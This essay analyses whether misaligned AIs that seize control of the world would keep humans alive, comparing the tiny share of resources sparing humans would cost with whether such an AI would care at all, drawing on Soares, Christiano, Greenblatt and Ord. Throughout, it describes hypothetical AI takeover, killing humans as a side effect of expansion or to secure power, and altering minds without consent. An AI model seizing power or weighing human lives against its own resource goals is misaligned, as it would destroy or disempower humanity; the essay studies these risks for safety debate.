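# How a negligible cost lets weak motives decide whether humanity survives an AI takeover

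## The question and the price of keeping humans alive

A misaligned AI acts against the intentions of the people who built it. Much of the writing on catastrophic risk from AI is about what would happen if such systems became far more capable than humans and took control of the world. People who agree that a takeover would be a disaster disagree about whether humans would survive it. Some expect everyone to die, because a superintelligence (an AI that outperforms humans at essentially every mental task) would have uses for the Earth and the Sun and no reason to leave either alone. Others answer that sparing humans would take so little of such an AI's resources that even a very weak reason to do it could be enough.

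Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. His *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) defines takeover as misaligned AIs, not controlled by any group of humans, seizing effectively all the power that Earth's civilisation has. He excludes cases in which the AIs bought their power from humans and largely kept their side of the deal, and cases in which digital descendants of humans, such as emulated minds, hold an appreciable share of the power. Somebody with human interests still has leverage in those cases, but not after a takeover as Greenblatt defines it, when human survival depends on what the AIs choose to do.

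### An AI that does not care either way

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about AI, wrote one of the plainest arguments that an AI takeover would lead to human extinction. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (April 2023), he asked what an AI would do if it gave no weight at all to whether humans live.

Such an AI needs no hostility to kill everyone. Living things store energy, and an AI could burn them to do whatever it was going to do anyway, only faster. Soares recalls, with a warning that he has not redone the sum in years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight delivers in a day. The natural reply is that this is nothing next to the energy in the rest of the solar system, so the AI might as well mine asteroids and leave people in peace. Soares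 thinks the reply makes the wrong comparison. An indifferent AI does not have to choose between the Sun and the biosphere. It will harvest both, so long as the biosphere holds more energy than it takes to collect. And the Sun alone would do: if the AI surrounds it with a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures a star's light, the Earth freezes. (He adds a security reason, which is that humans who have built one superintelligence might build a rival to it.)

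Humans have far more power than cows and have not wiped them out. Soares says this is because humans cannot yet rearrange the matter in a cow into something more useful to them. He considers horses a better precedent. The number of horses fell dramatically once cars arrived, and the rest remain because some people like having them around. An AI that liked having humans around would spare them for the same reason, but it would not be indifferent to them.

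Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, returned to the point in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the page *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* they grant that the amounts are small. The Earth catches about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, and eight billion people need roughly 800 gigawatts to stay alive. But the AI starts out on Earth, where it can boil the oceans to cool its computers and turn the planet's matter into space probes, and holding back would slow it down. Their main answer is that needing few resources is no reason to do something. Hardly anyone keeps a pile of forty-one stones in the house, though it would be easy to do.

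The other side does not dispute any of this. Greenblatt writes that if the AIs had effectively all power, did not care about humans and had no outside incentive to spare them, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. He and Soares disagree about whether the AI would be indifferent, a question that Soares's post does not argue in depth. Its last imagined objector expects the AI "to care about us at least a tiny bit". Soares calls this a common intuition and says only that making an AI care a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment. When commenters pressed him, he added a line at the top of the post saying that it concerned a truly indifferent AI. He also acknowledged that the argument does not by itself show that we will all probably die. That conclusion also requires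 the claim that AI is unlikely to care about us at all.

### How much does the AI gain by killing us?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied under the post. He first complained that Soares had given no numbers. "How many more resources can an AI get by killing humans?" Christiano asked, and guessed between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion.

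Christiano noted that a trillionth of humanity's resources comes to about $100 a year for the entire species. A billionth is $100,000 a year, about what a small charity spends. He argued that if this is all the AI stands to gain, even tiny preferences for or against humans will matter more than the side effects of grabbing resources, and the debate should be about whether the AI has such preferences.

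Christiano got to his range by asking what the AI would lose by sparing humans. He dismissed the energy in the biosphere as negligible and worried more about the habitat. An AI that builds industry as fast as it can will wreck the climate and kill a great many people as a side effect, which he considered a much more plausible cause of death than a Dyson sphere. To avoid this, the AI must build somewhat more slowly. Christiano guessed that the slowdown would be "more like a month than a year". On MIRI's picture of technological progress, which is much faster than his own, he thought it would be hours or days.

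The faster an AI outgrows the Earth, the less time it loses by being careful with the planet, and the less it gives up by keeping humans alive. So the people most convinced that humans will die, who expect this growth to be fast, are also committed to the smallest estimate of what the AI would give up by sparing them. Their position is still consistent, because they argue that the AI would have no motive at all to spare humans.

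### What a month is worth

Keeping humans alive would deprive the AI of some material and some time. The loss of material is far too small to matter. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that a civilisation starting from Earth could at most affect a region holding between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. If the AI left humans the Sun and all its planets for ever, it would give up only one of those stars.

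Time is more expensive, because the region is shrinking. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, and it carries distant galaxies away until not even light sent from here could catch them. Ord puts the present limit at 16.5 billion light years. Inside it lie about 20 billion galaxies, which make up the reachable universe (Ord calls it the "affectable" universe). Each year the radius of this sphere shrinks by about one light year. Volume goes with the cube of the radius, so the share lost in a year is about three times the share by which the radius shrinks:

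3 × (1 ÷ 16.5 billion) ≈ 1 ÷ 5.5 billion

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year. A month's delay then loses one part in 60 billion, or a quarter of a galaxy. Ord finds much the same relative losses if the AI's probes travel at any speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. The figures assume the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, and Ord warns that the limits would need a new analysis if that model turned out to be badly wrong.

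They also assume that nobody else is competing for the galaxies. If alien civilisations are expanding towards us, an AI that sets out late also loses territory to them. Such civilisations are probably at least 100 million light years away, because if they were common enough to be closer, one would likely have taken the Earth already. At that distance, an AI that delays by a year loses roughly one part in 100 million of what it could otherwise have had. This estimate is loose, and would be about three times higher if rivals surrounded the AI and lower if they were further away.

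| Delay | Share of resources lost, no rivals | Share lost, rivals 100 million light years away |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 1 in 1.8 trillion | 1 in 37 billion |
| One month | 1 in 60 billion | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| One year | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| Five years | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 20 million |

In a universe without rivals, Christiano's range of a billionth to a trillionth therefore covers any delay from about five years down to about two days, so his guess of a month could be far off and still fall within the range. With rivals, the margin for error is much smaller, because a month's delay already corresponds to just under a billionth and a year's delay exceeds the top of the range by a factor of ten.

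These losses are still enormous in absolute terms, since a quarter of a galaxy is billions of stars, but Ord thinks the relative loss is the relevant one for most purposes. He notes that waiting a year would make up for the loss if it made the spacecraft even one part in 5 billion faster. An AI might well want to wait for reasons like that, or to make sure it can trust its probes before sending them out of its reach. If it was going to pause anyway, it would lose less by sparing humans during that time than the table suggests.

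Some AIs would lose much more by keeping humans alive. Greenblatt mentions impatient AIs and races between AIs. An AI that values everything 1% less for each year it has to wait loses about one part in 1,200 by waiting a month, some 50 million times Ord's figure. In a race, several AIs compete for territory and cannot coordinate, so one that slows down for a month may lose a substantial part of its own share to the others. The table doesn't show this because it gives the loss to all the AIs taken together. The small loss applies to an AI, or a group of AIs acting together, that is patient and has no serious competitor nearby.

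### Three things the AI could pay for

Greenblatt separates "keeping humans alive" into three outcomes, which require different amounts of the AI's resources. The most demanding is to preserve the Earth, which means industrialising without catastrophic damage to the environment. He thinks even this would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources.

Keeping people physically alive would take fewer resources if the AI didn't also preserve the planet. It could boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping humans in some kind of shelter. Greenblatt expects this to slow the AI's expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year, and estimates that it would use well under a billionth of the AI's resources.

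Keeping humans only as uploads, meaning that the AI scans each person's brain and runs it as software, would take the smallest share of the AI's resources. Greenblatt estimates about a trillionth, and possibly less. In the discussion below the notes, though, he says that keeping people physically alive would not take much more than uploading them, and he asks how likely an AI is to spend one ten-billionth of its resources on this.

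These estimates are guesses about the engineering of a civilisation that does not exist, and Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. Different people reached similar figures, but the figures are hardly independent, because nearly all of them depend mainly on a judgement about the length of the delay. For the argument about motives, "a billionth or less" is a good enough estimate. Even if it were too low by a factor of a hundred, the AI would be giving up one part in ten million.

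### What counts as surviving

Uploads make it necessary to define death. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death if the person would object on reflection, either to being uploaded or to what happened to them afterwards, but not if they consented to it or would be fine with it on reflection. He also counts changes that an AI makes to someone without their informed consent, if the person would consider the change as bad as dying or if it turns them into someone extremely different. By this definition, an AI that rewired every brain to approve of it would have killed everyone, even if their bodies were still alive.

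Extinction means that the takeover causes every human in this universe to be dead, in that sense, within 300 years. This period is long enough to include a slow extinction, such as one in which the AI prevents people from having children. It is still extinction if the AI later simulates new humans who do not descend from those now living. It is not extinction if humans, properly informed and free to continue, decide to stop existing or to turn themselves into something no longer human.

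Soares defines survival differently. In his replies to Christiano, he accepts that an AI could plausibly save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens, and he does not claim with high confidence that humanity won't get "a small future" on a converted asteroid or in an alien zoo. But he sees no plausible way for humanity to continue without first going through something he would squarely call death, with everyone's bodies consumed along the way. He also does not count replacing people with an optimised imitation of them as survival. Some of the disagreement about whether "everyone dies" is over how to classify these cases, so two people could expect the same events and still give opposite answers.

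On either definition, humans who survive a takeover have lost control of the future. Greenblatt stresses that they are still disempowered and that the future would likely be much less good than it could have been. The forum essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes how a sufficiently dominant AI can keep humanity alive using few of its resources, while humanity can flourish only as far as its allotted share permits. If the AI gives humanity a billionth of what it owns, the rest goes to whatever else it values.

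Soares cares mainly about what becomes of the reachable universe, and thinks that whether a few humans survive in a corner of it matters little by comparison. One commenter objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who ends up with the galaxies, so telling them that they will almost certainly be killed is misleading unless it is true. Soares rejected the charge, and guessed that people who claim these priorities would find on reflection that they were mistaken about them. Christiano had already said that the exact odds of mass death have little effect on how much he worries about AI, because he finds billions of deaths unacceptable whether the chance is 10% or 90%, and because he too wants humanity to build a flourishing civilisation and not merely stay alive.

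## The argument, premise by premise

The case for human survival compares two fractions. One is the share of its long-run resources that the AI gives up by sparing humans, written c. The other, w, is the largest share it would be willing to give up for that purpose. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Sparing humans costs the AI a fraction c of its resources.
2. The AI has some motive to spare humans, for which it would give up a fraction w.
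3. w is greater than c.
4. The AI has no stronger motive that points the other way.
5. The AI acts on its small motives as well as its large ones.

Therefore, humans live.

The conclusion follows if all five premises are true, so anyone who expects extinction has to reject at least one. Premise 3 implies premise 2, but keeping them separate helps because the best-known pessimists dispute premise 2. Yudkowsky and Soares write in the If Anyone Builds It supplement that the AI would need to care "at least a little", and that "it probably won't".

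"Humans live" also has a narrower meaning than it seems to. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt lists three ways people could die: the AI kills them to win or keep power, its industry destroys what they need to live, or it actively wants them dead. He thinks a very small motive could prevent most deaths from industry but would do little about the other two. Sparing people during a takeover can require a large sacrifice. If it lowers the AI's chance of winning by one in a thousand, the AI gives up a thousandth of what it expects to gain, which is a million times more than a billionth. The sacrifice is smaller once the AI is secure. Christiano guessed, in his comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to guard against humans and face much less than a one-in-a-billion chance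 of serious trouble from them.

If c is a billionth, the size of the motive hardly matters. Suppose one person thinks the AI would give up a hundredth of its resources for humans and another thinks it would give up a millionth. Their estimates differ by a factor of ten thousand, yet both should expect humans to live. If c were a thousandth, only the first should expect that. At a billionth, the outcome still depends on whether the AI has any motive at all and whether that motive favors humans, since a faint wish to be rid of them would also take few resources to act on.

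A motive can still be too weak, and this is easy to misjudge when you think in lives and stars instead of fractions. A reader who replied to Greenblatt on Redwood's blog imagined an AI that counts each human it kills as a loss of 1 unit and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000, and supposed that it would slow its expansion to keep people alive. For this AI, killing eight billion people would be as bad as losing eight million stars. But the reachable universe holds at least 10²¹ stars, so w is less than 10⁻¹⁴. On Ord's figures for how fast galaxies slip out of reach, a delay of somewhere between 13 seconds and 21 minutes would lose eight million stars, and the AI would wait no longer than that to spare everyone. The reader chose the numbers only to show the pattern, and an AI that minded each death a million times more would be willing to wait a month.

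### A hundred dollars a year

Christiano thinks w could easily exceed c mainly because of a comparison with people. He values a trillionth of humanity's resources at $100 a year. That fits the International Monetary Fund's figure for world output in 2023, the year he wrote, which was $105.69 trillion (Statistics Times, 2024). Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026* projects output of $123.6 trillion, which would make a trillionth about $124.

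Christiano wrote that most humans and human societies would spend much more than a trillionth of what they have on all sorts of goals, including preserving the environment, helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, not killing people whom we mostly don't care about, and respecting gods who matter to a culture but whom we are fairly sure don't exist. Preserving the environment is easier to price than some of the others. The United States spends roughly $1.2 billion a year on endangered and threatened species, according to the Associated Press (Brown and Flesher, 2024, *America spends $1.2 billion a year on endangered species*). This one country's spending on one cause is about one part in 90,000 of world output, or more than ten thousand times a billionth.

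The comparison is weaker than it looks in one respect, because humanity's resources belong to eight billion people with different tastes. World output comes to about $13,000 per person, and one person who spends 1% of that on a hobby has spent more than a trillionth of the total. So it is no surprise that humanity spends $100 a year on almost anything one can name. If a takeover leaves a single AI in charge, or many copies with the same values, there is no minority with unusual values to provide for humans when the majority doesn't care. A large and varied population of AIs would be more like humanity in this way.

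But Christiano was also talking about individual humans, and for them the comparison does not depend on pooling. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so someone who takes one second to step around a beetle has given it about thirty billionths of a year. Plenty of people do this without caring much about beetles. Their behavior shows that a mind with a human mixture of values passes the threshold for many things, but we cannot tell from the $100 figure whether an AI's values would be mixed in the same way.

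### How low cost changes the odds

A made-up example shows how much difference a low cost makes. Suppose we know nothing about the strength of the AI's motive except that w lies somewhere between 10⁻¹⁵ and 1, and that it is equally likely to fall in each of the fifteen factors of ten in between. If c is 10⁻², w exceeds c only when it falls in the top two, so the chance is 2 in 15, or about 13%. If c is 10⁻⁹, w can fall in any of the top nine, and the chance is 9 in 15, or 60%. In general:

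chance that w exceeds c = log₁₀(1 ÷ c) ÷ 15

This assumes that the AI has some motive. If there is a chance z that it has none, so that w is exactly zero, the result must be multiplied by 1 − z. For example, a 50% chance of no motive halves every figure.

| Cost of sparing humans (c) | AI certainly has some motive | 50% chance of no motive | 95% chance of no motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 13% | 7% | 0.7% |
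| 10⁻⁶ | 40% | 20% | 2% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 60% | 30% | 3% |
| 10⁻¹² | 80% | 40% | 4% |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 100% | 50% | 5% |

A low cost makes no difference if the AI has no motive to keep humans alive, so however small c becomes, the chance that w exceeds it never rises above 1 − z. In the middle column, cutting the cost a thousandfold, from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹², raises the chance from 30% to 40%. Keeping the cost at 10⁻⁹ and halving the chance of no motive, from 50% to 25%, raises it to 45%. For someone who is 95% sure that the AI would not care at all, the chance cannot exceed 5%, however little it costs to keep humans alive.

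These percentages are not estimates. They depend heavily on the bottom of the range for w, which is arbitrary. If w could be as small as 10⁻³⁰, with every factor of ten still equally likely, the 60% would fall to 30%. If the range stopped at 10⁻¹², it would rise to 75%. No fact about AI systems justifies a particular lower limit, or the assumption that every factor of ten is equally likely. The example is useful for comparing errors in c and z. A tenfold error in c changes the result by less than seven percentage points, while an error in z rescales the whole result. The calculation also leaves out premises 4 and 5, which can only lower the percentages.

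### Needing little and having it

Even if an AI would need to care only very little, it doesn't follow that it probably cares that much. Engineering and astronomy support the claim that a billionth of its concern would be enough, but they can't establish whether it has that much concern, which depends on how it acquires its motives.

Sliding from "the cost is negligible" to "they care enough to pay it" is tempting because it does no harm when we talk about people. We know enough about people to safely assume that they would give a billionth of their income to save a stranger's life. Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It* gives an example in which people don't help, which is that hardly anyone gives the nearest anthill the negligible amount of sugar it would take to keep the ants well fed.

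People can agree on how few resources an AI would need to keep humans alive and still disagree widely about whether it would want to. Greenblatt thinks it is perhaps 85% likely that an AI which takes over will have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, counting motives that come from payment by others. The reader with the eight million stars found the form of his argument reasonable and shared many of his intuitions, but put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10–15%, also counting payment. Another commenter on the notes observed that a little caring has high expected value when so few resources are needed, but that this is different from a better-than-even chance that the AI's motives have the right structure. The structure matters because an AI might mildly prefer a world with humans in it but be unwilling to give up any fixed share of its wealth for one.

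Cost still affects the odds. Someone who is unsure how strong the AI's motive is, and thinks there is a fair chance that it is very weak, should become more hopeful on learning that c is 10⁻⁹ rather than 10⁻². In the made-up example, the chance of survival rises more than fourfold, whatever the value of z. But if that chance starts below 1%, a fourfold rise still leaves extinction very likely.

### When an AI doesn't act on a small motive

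Even if the AI has a small motive that favours humans, Greenblatt thinks there is about a 20% chance that it would not be enough, for three kinds of reason: impatience, races between AIs, and tiny priorities that an AI never acts on.

Strictly speaking, impatience undermines premise 3, because it raises the cost of a delay to the AI. Greenblatt's exception covers AIs for which a month's delay costs much more than one part in a million. That takes very little impatience, since a month already costs one part in a million if the AI values things about a thousandth of a percent less for each year it has to wait. At 1% a year, a month costs one part in 1,200, and the chance that w exceeds c in the made-up example falls from 60% to about 20%. Such an AI places almost no value on galaxies that it could reach only in millions of years, so it no longer counts the enormous total that made a month look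 trivial.

Greenblatt notes that most kinds of impatience also make a takeover less likely. An AI that discounts the future heavily has less to gain from a takeover, especially if much of the value is gone by the time it finishes, and has more reason to accept a deal with humans now. This is reassuring about very impatient AIs, but not much help with slightly impatient ones. If a takeover takes five years, an AI that discounts at 1% a year loses only about 5% of the value by waiting, and would have to discount at about 13% a year to lose half. An AI that discounts at between a thousandth of a percent and several percent a year could be patient enough to want a takeover but too impatient to accept a month's delay for the sake of a tiny motive to keep humans alive. A stronger motive could make up for this. Greenblatt gives perhaps a 30% chance that the AI would devote more than a thousandth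 of its resources to keeping humans alive, and a thousandth would just cover a month's delay at 1% a year.

A race between AIs that cannot coordinate has a similar effect, because it too makes delay expensive.

Neglect is a different failure, in which w is greater than c and the AI knows it but never acts on it. Greenblatt says that humans and their organisations "basically never do a good job" with tiny priorities that take few resources and are unrelated to what they are already doing. He attributes this partly to transaction costs, since the effort of noticing a goal, working out what it requires and getting someone to do it can be greater than the goal is worth. A person willing to spend a billionth of a year on a goal has about three hundredths of a second for it, which is too short even to recall the goal.

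American spending on endangered species is a good example. Nearly half of it goes to salmon and steelhead trout. Brown and Flesher report that in 2020 the government spent $100 on the Virginia fringed mountain snail and nothing on more than 200 other species listed as threatened or endangered. The law requires the government to work for the recovery of the species it lists, so it has officially adopted these goals. Some would be cheap to pursue. Leah Gerber, a conservation scientist at Arizona State University, told the reporters that a tiny fraction of the spotted owl's budget could save whole species of cacti.

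Part of the trouble is that deciding how to help a species is expensive. More than half of the Fish and Wildlife Service's recovery plans are over twenty years old, and its environmental review staff shrank by a fifth over two decades while the list of species grew. A climate law later provided $62.5 million to hire biologists to write recovery plans, for 32 species at first and eventually for as many as 300. Even if they reach 300, that is over $200,000 per species, or two thousand times what the government spent on the snail, before anyone carries out the plans.

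An AI would be in a better position than the Fish and Wildlife Service. A billionth of the reachable universe is about twenty galaxies, and working out how to house eight billion people would take a tiny fraction of that. Greenblatt also suggests that AIs running a massive industrial expansion might be better placed than human organisations to look after small priorities. Humans would also be hard to overlook, since they live where the AI would start building. Faith Campbell, a conservationist whom Brown and Flesher interviewed, said that plants lack the political clout of the big animals that "attract favorable attention or get in people's way". Humans would certainly be in the AI's way, but this only guarantees that it would notice them.

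Another worry is that the AI might start to save humans and not finish. One commenter on the notes imagined an AI that usually takes the option it values most but sometimes randomly takes a lesser one. If it could preserve the Earth in a single step, a slight preference for doing so would give it some chance of choosing that step. If preserving the Earth takes a long plan, the AI could change its mind at any step and do something it likes better. For example, with a 99% chance of continuing at each step, it would complete a hundred-step plan 37% of the time and a five-hundred-step plan less than 1% of the time. But an AI that abandoned its plans so easily would be unlikely to have taken over the world, and Greenblatt argues more generally that selection for capability should remove most of the obvious kinds of irrationality.

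However, sparing humans would probably take a long plan, not just a decision to leave them alone. Suppose the AI surrounds the Sun with a swarm of solar collectors and wants some light to reach the Earth. According to a note in the If Anyone Builds It supplement, the swarm would need gaps that follow the Earth around its orbit. These would be awkward to arrange because collectors nearer the Sun circle it faster than the Earth does. The AI would also have to aim the swarm's waste heat away from the Earth to avoid overheating it. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is probably possible but would require effort.

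Greenblatt considers it plausible but unlikely that an AI would be slightly motivated to keep humans alive, understand this about itself and still never act on it. The species figures suggest that neglect is common among organisations with small budgets and too few staff, and an AI that has just taken over the world is not in that position. But the AI would have much less time than the agencies have had. The mountain snail has been found only once in 35 years, and the government can still decide to spend more on it. An AI whose industry is heating the oceans would have to provide for humans before the planet becomes unlivable, perhaps within months, while it still has only one planet's resources and much else to build.

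## Two meanings of caring a little

In arguing for survival, Greenblatt infers that an AI that cares slightly about humans would spend a small share of its resources on them. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* called this inference a fallacy and explained why with an example about buying fruit.

Suppose you value a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05. You care about apples a little, a hundredth as much as peaches. But you would just eat peaches, rather than buy apples on 1% of your shopping trips. Even if you liked some variety, apples might be only your tenth favourite fruit, and you could be satisfied with your favourite five and never buy an apple.

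The hundredth here is the ratio between how much the shopper values an apple and a peach, not the share of the money spent on apples. The shopper chooses the peach on every trip, and a richer shopper just buys more peaches. The commenter thinks an AI would treat galaxies the same way by default. A galaxy contains about a hundred billion stars, so it is extremely useful even if it is only a billionth of what the AI can reach. The AI would need something like a strong taste for variety before a slight preference for saving the Earth could compete. Greenblatt gave about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. The commenter thought he had this backwards, because small motives normally fail.

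### Caring by share and caring by comparison

An AI cares about humans by share if it is willing to use a set fraction of its resources for them, however much it has. It cares by comparison if it gives humans a resource only when it has no other use for that resource that it values more. The shopper cares about apples by comparison. A reader on Redwood's blog imagined an AI that cares about humans in the same way and would give up at most eight million stars to keep everyone alive.

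An AI that cares a little about humans might value their survival slightly compared with other things it wants, or it might set aside a small share of its resources for them. Either AI would keep humans alive if this used up nothing it wanted. They would act differently if it meant delaying their expansion into space by a month, which loses about a quarter of a galaxy on Ord's figures. If the first AI values humanity's survival as much as a thousandth of a galaxy, or around a hundred million stars, then it values a quarter of a galaxy 250 times as much. It doesn't wait, and everyone dies, even though the delay would have used only one part in 60 billion of its resources. If the second AI sets aside a billionth of its resources for humans, it has about twenty galaxies to use for them. That is enough for a delay of roughly five years, so it waits the month and humans live.

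It helps to write this out. If an AI that cares by comparison could own W galaxies in all, and values humanity at v galaxies, then the largest share it would give up is

w = v ÷ W

which in this case is 0.001 ÷ 20 billion, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. For an AI that cares by share, w is a constant and W makes no difference to it. The exact number of galaxies doesn't change the outcome here. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts it at about 4 billion instead of Ord's 20 billion, which would cut the loss from a month's delay to about a twentieth of a galaxy. This is still fifty times what the AI thinks humanity is worth.

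A bigger universe would therefore make humans easier to spare for an AI that cares by share, but harder to spare for one that cares by comparison. Suppose the reachable region had ten times the radius, with galaxies just as densely packed and the edge still closing in by a light year each year. A month's delay would then put a hundred times as many galaxies out of reach as it does now, but they would be only a tenth as large a share of the total.

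The same AI could even switch from sparing humans to killing them without changing its values. Suppose it believes at first that it can never leave the Milky Way. The thousandth of a galaxy it would give up for humans is then a thousandth of everything it could own, so it appears to care a great deal about them. Waiting a month would lose it only the energy the stars give off in that time, because gravity keeps the expansion of space from carrying any of them away. Then it works out how to send probes to other galaxies. A month's delay would now lose it a quarter of a galaxy, so it kills the humans rather than wait.

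Ord measures the loss from a delay as a share of the reachable universe, but his reasons for doing so don't apply to saving humans. He considers gains such as faster spacecraft, which bring benefits across the whole reachable universe, so both the gains and the loss grow with its size. Saving eight billion people on one planet is a gain of fixed size, unless the AI values it as a share of its wealth.

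The distinction also weakens Christiano's evidence from human spending. His trillionth of humanity's resources was only about $100 a year, while a trillionth of the reachable universe is a fiftieth of a galaxy, or about two billion stars. People who care about a cause only by comparison will still often give it $100, because there is little else they would rather do with so small a sum. Nobody has had to decide whether to give up resources on the scale of two billion stars for a minor cause. Christiano's examples fit the view that people care by share, but we would expect to see many of them even if people cared only by comparison.

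Another commenter on Greenblatt's notes estimated how much computing power an AI would give up by leaving people in their bodies. The estimate uses 10³⁵ operations per second per kilogram of matter as a plausible lower bound for the best possible computer. A person weighs about 80 kilograms and might need a hundred times that weight in supplies and surroundings to live in minimal comfort. That much matter could instead perform about 10³⁹ operations every second, as many as all existing computers would perform in three billion years. The commenter expects that most AIs would prefer a world with humans to an otherwise identical world without them, but would give up the humans for one more solar system of computers.

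This figure is frightening only to someone comparing absolute amounts. At eight tonnes each, eight billion people would take up 64 billion tonnes, about three parts in 10¹⁷ of the Sun's mass. An AI that judged the amount as a share of its resources could spare this many times over. Someone else replied to the commenter that, if the argument worked, it would apply to their own values too, and that on reflection they would most prefer a universe without biological humans. They found this "kind of heretical" but weren't convinced it was wrong.

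### Would a capable mind refuse the galaxy?

Greenblatt answered the fruit example by saying that a small motive means the AI would actually give up between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. This is caring by share, and he would call the shopper's attitude to apples a slight preference. He accepts that the size of the universe can swamp a slight preference, and that an AI which cares only about the final arrangement of matter will not spare anyone, since it has no reason to favour whichever creatures used the matter first.

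But Greenblatt points out that people have other sorts of motives all the time. Even relatively utilitarian people, who judge actions mainly by how much good they do in total, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy, or kill aliens for their resources when leaving them alone meant giving up so little. Adding up the lives on each side can't explain this, because a galaxy of a hundred billion stars would outweigh everyone now alive if it supported just one person for every twelve stars or so. Greenblatt predicts that an AI's kindness could be like this too, and wouldn't depend on "exactly how big is the cosmic endowment", meaning everything the AI could ever reach.

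In reply, a commenter granted that caring by share describes some common human behaviour and would also suit a mind made up of many competing parts. But they thought it a bad fit for a typical AI trained by reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from rewards for its actions. Another commenter attributed the human behaviour to scope insensitivity, the tendency to respond similarly to amounts of very different sizes. For example, someone might offer about as much money to save two thousand birds as to save two hundred thousand. Greenblatt seemed to be predicting that a superintelligence would have this trait, an idea the commenter found "absolutely bonkers". They argued that the trait is especially unlikely to carry over to a superintelligence because a general version of it would badly damage many of the AI's abilities.

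This argument works when the AI is making a mistake. An AI that treated a thousand computer chips as roughly equivalent to ten would plan badly, and training for capability should remove the habit. But an AI could refuse to kill for a galaxy without misjudging how big a galaxy is. A woman who won't murder a stranger for a million dollars, or for a hundred million, still knows which sum is larger. An AI could calculate how many stars it would lose by waiting, and wait anyway. It would end up with one part in 60 billion less, and it is hard to see what this would prevent it from doing.

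There are two better reasons for doubt. First, people can't really picture a hundred billion stars, so when they say they would refuse the galaxy, they may be answering much as they would if offered a gold mine. Their refusal may reflect principle, a failure of imagination, or both, and a mind that fully grasped the offer might accept it. Second, if an AI's rewards in training come mostly from tasks in which more is always better, its values may take the same form, with each additional galaxy worth as much as the first.

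Greenblatt claims only that other forms of preference are plausible. A superintelligence might not value everything in proportion to its amount, or might care about more than how matter ends up, and its preferences could still be very unlike ours. He thinks it is far from obvious that every advanced mind would care only about how matter is arranged on a cosmic scale, and the replies don't show that every one would.

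### Many small causes

An AI that cares by share may still have too little to give humans. One commenter on the notes suggested that the AI could want to give similar small shares to a vast number of other things. Slowing down for a few weeks or months might then lose it far more galaxies than it had available for humans.

How many other things would it take? If an AI divides its wealth equally among N causes, each gets 1 ÷ N. A month's delay loses one part in 60 billion, so an AI could have up to 60 billion causes and humanity's share would still cover the month. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the supplement to their book, suppose for the sake of argument that an AI picks up a preference for free people getting what they want as one "among millions or billions of preferences". Even with a billion causes, each would get about twenty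 galaxies. (Yudkowsky and Soares don't think this would save us. They expect the AI's other preferences to distort the one about people.)

| Number of equal causes | Share for each | Longest delay the share covers, no rivals | Longest delay, rivals 100 million light years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | about 5,000 years | about 100 years |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 5 years | about 5 weeks |
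| 60 billion | 1 in 60 billion | 1 month | about 15 hours |
| 1 trillion | 1 in 1 trillion | about 2 days | less than an hour |

If there are no alien rivals, other causes seriously threaten humans' chances only when there are tens of billions of such causes, or when humans rank far below the average one. With alien rivals, about a billion causes would make a month's delay doubtful. The commenter described the competing causes as "nigh-infinite", and an AI that gave some weight to every animal, or to every kind of mind that could exist, would have more than 60 billion causes.

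Not all of these causes would compete with us. If the AI cares a little about whales, forests and old cathedrals as well as people, a month's pause could help save all of them. It would lose the same quarter of a galaxy whether it paused for one cause or a thousand, so their shares would add up. As another commenter pointed out, an AI that cared about whales and chimpanzees as much as about humans would have to do much more, because it would have to protect whole ecosystems. But Greenblatt's estimate for preserving the entire Earth is still below a billionth. Humans compete mainly with causes that gain nothing from a pause on Earth, such as whatever the AI wants to build in the galaxies it would lose.

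The commenter who raised the problem of many causes also worried about caring by comparison. An AI might care about humans a little but always find a better use for each block of resources. The commenter thought it strange to be confident, without more argument than Greenblatt had given, that an AI would instead care by share and have few competing causes. Greenblatt, by then somewhat less optimistic, put the chance that an AI would care enough for its own reasons at about 35%, which the commenter considered high but not crazy.

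### Why an AI's answers don't reveal its share

Asking an AI would be a useful way to find out how it cares. Suppose researchers repeatedly offer an AI a choice between turning a galaxy into something it finds useful and having a preserved Earth instead, and it picks the Earth about once in a thousand times. This looks like a share of one thousandth, which would be more than enough to save us.

But the AI could simply be one that usually takes the option it values most and sometimes takes a lesser one at random. The commenter with the peaches and apples, who had such an AI in mind, used a common model in which the chance of picking an option depends on the exponential of its value:

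chance of picking the Earth = e^(value of the Earth) ÷ sum of e^(value) over all the options

If there are two options and the Earth is worth 7 units less than the other option, the AI will pick the Earth about once in 1,100 tries. It nearly always prefers the other option and occasionally slips, which is different from setting aside a thousandth of its resources for the Earth. If a plan to save the Earth required the same slip three times in a row, the odds would fall to about one in 1.3 billion.

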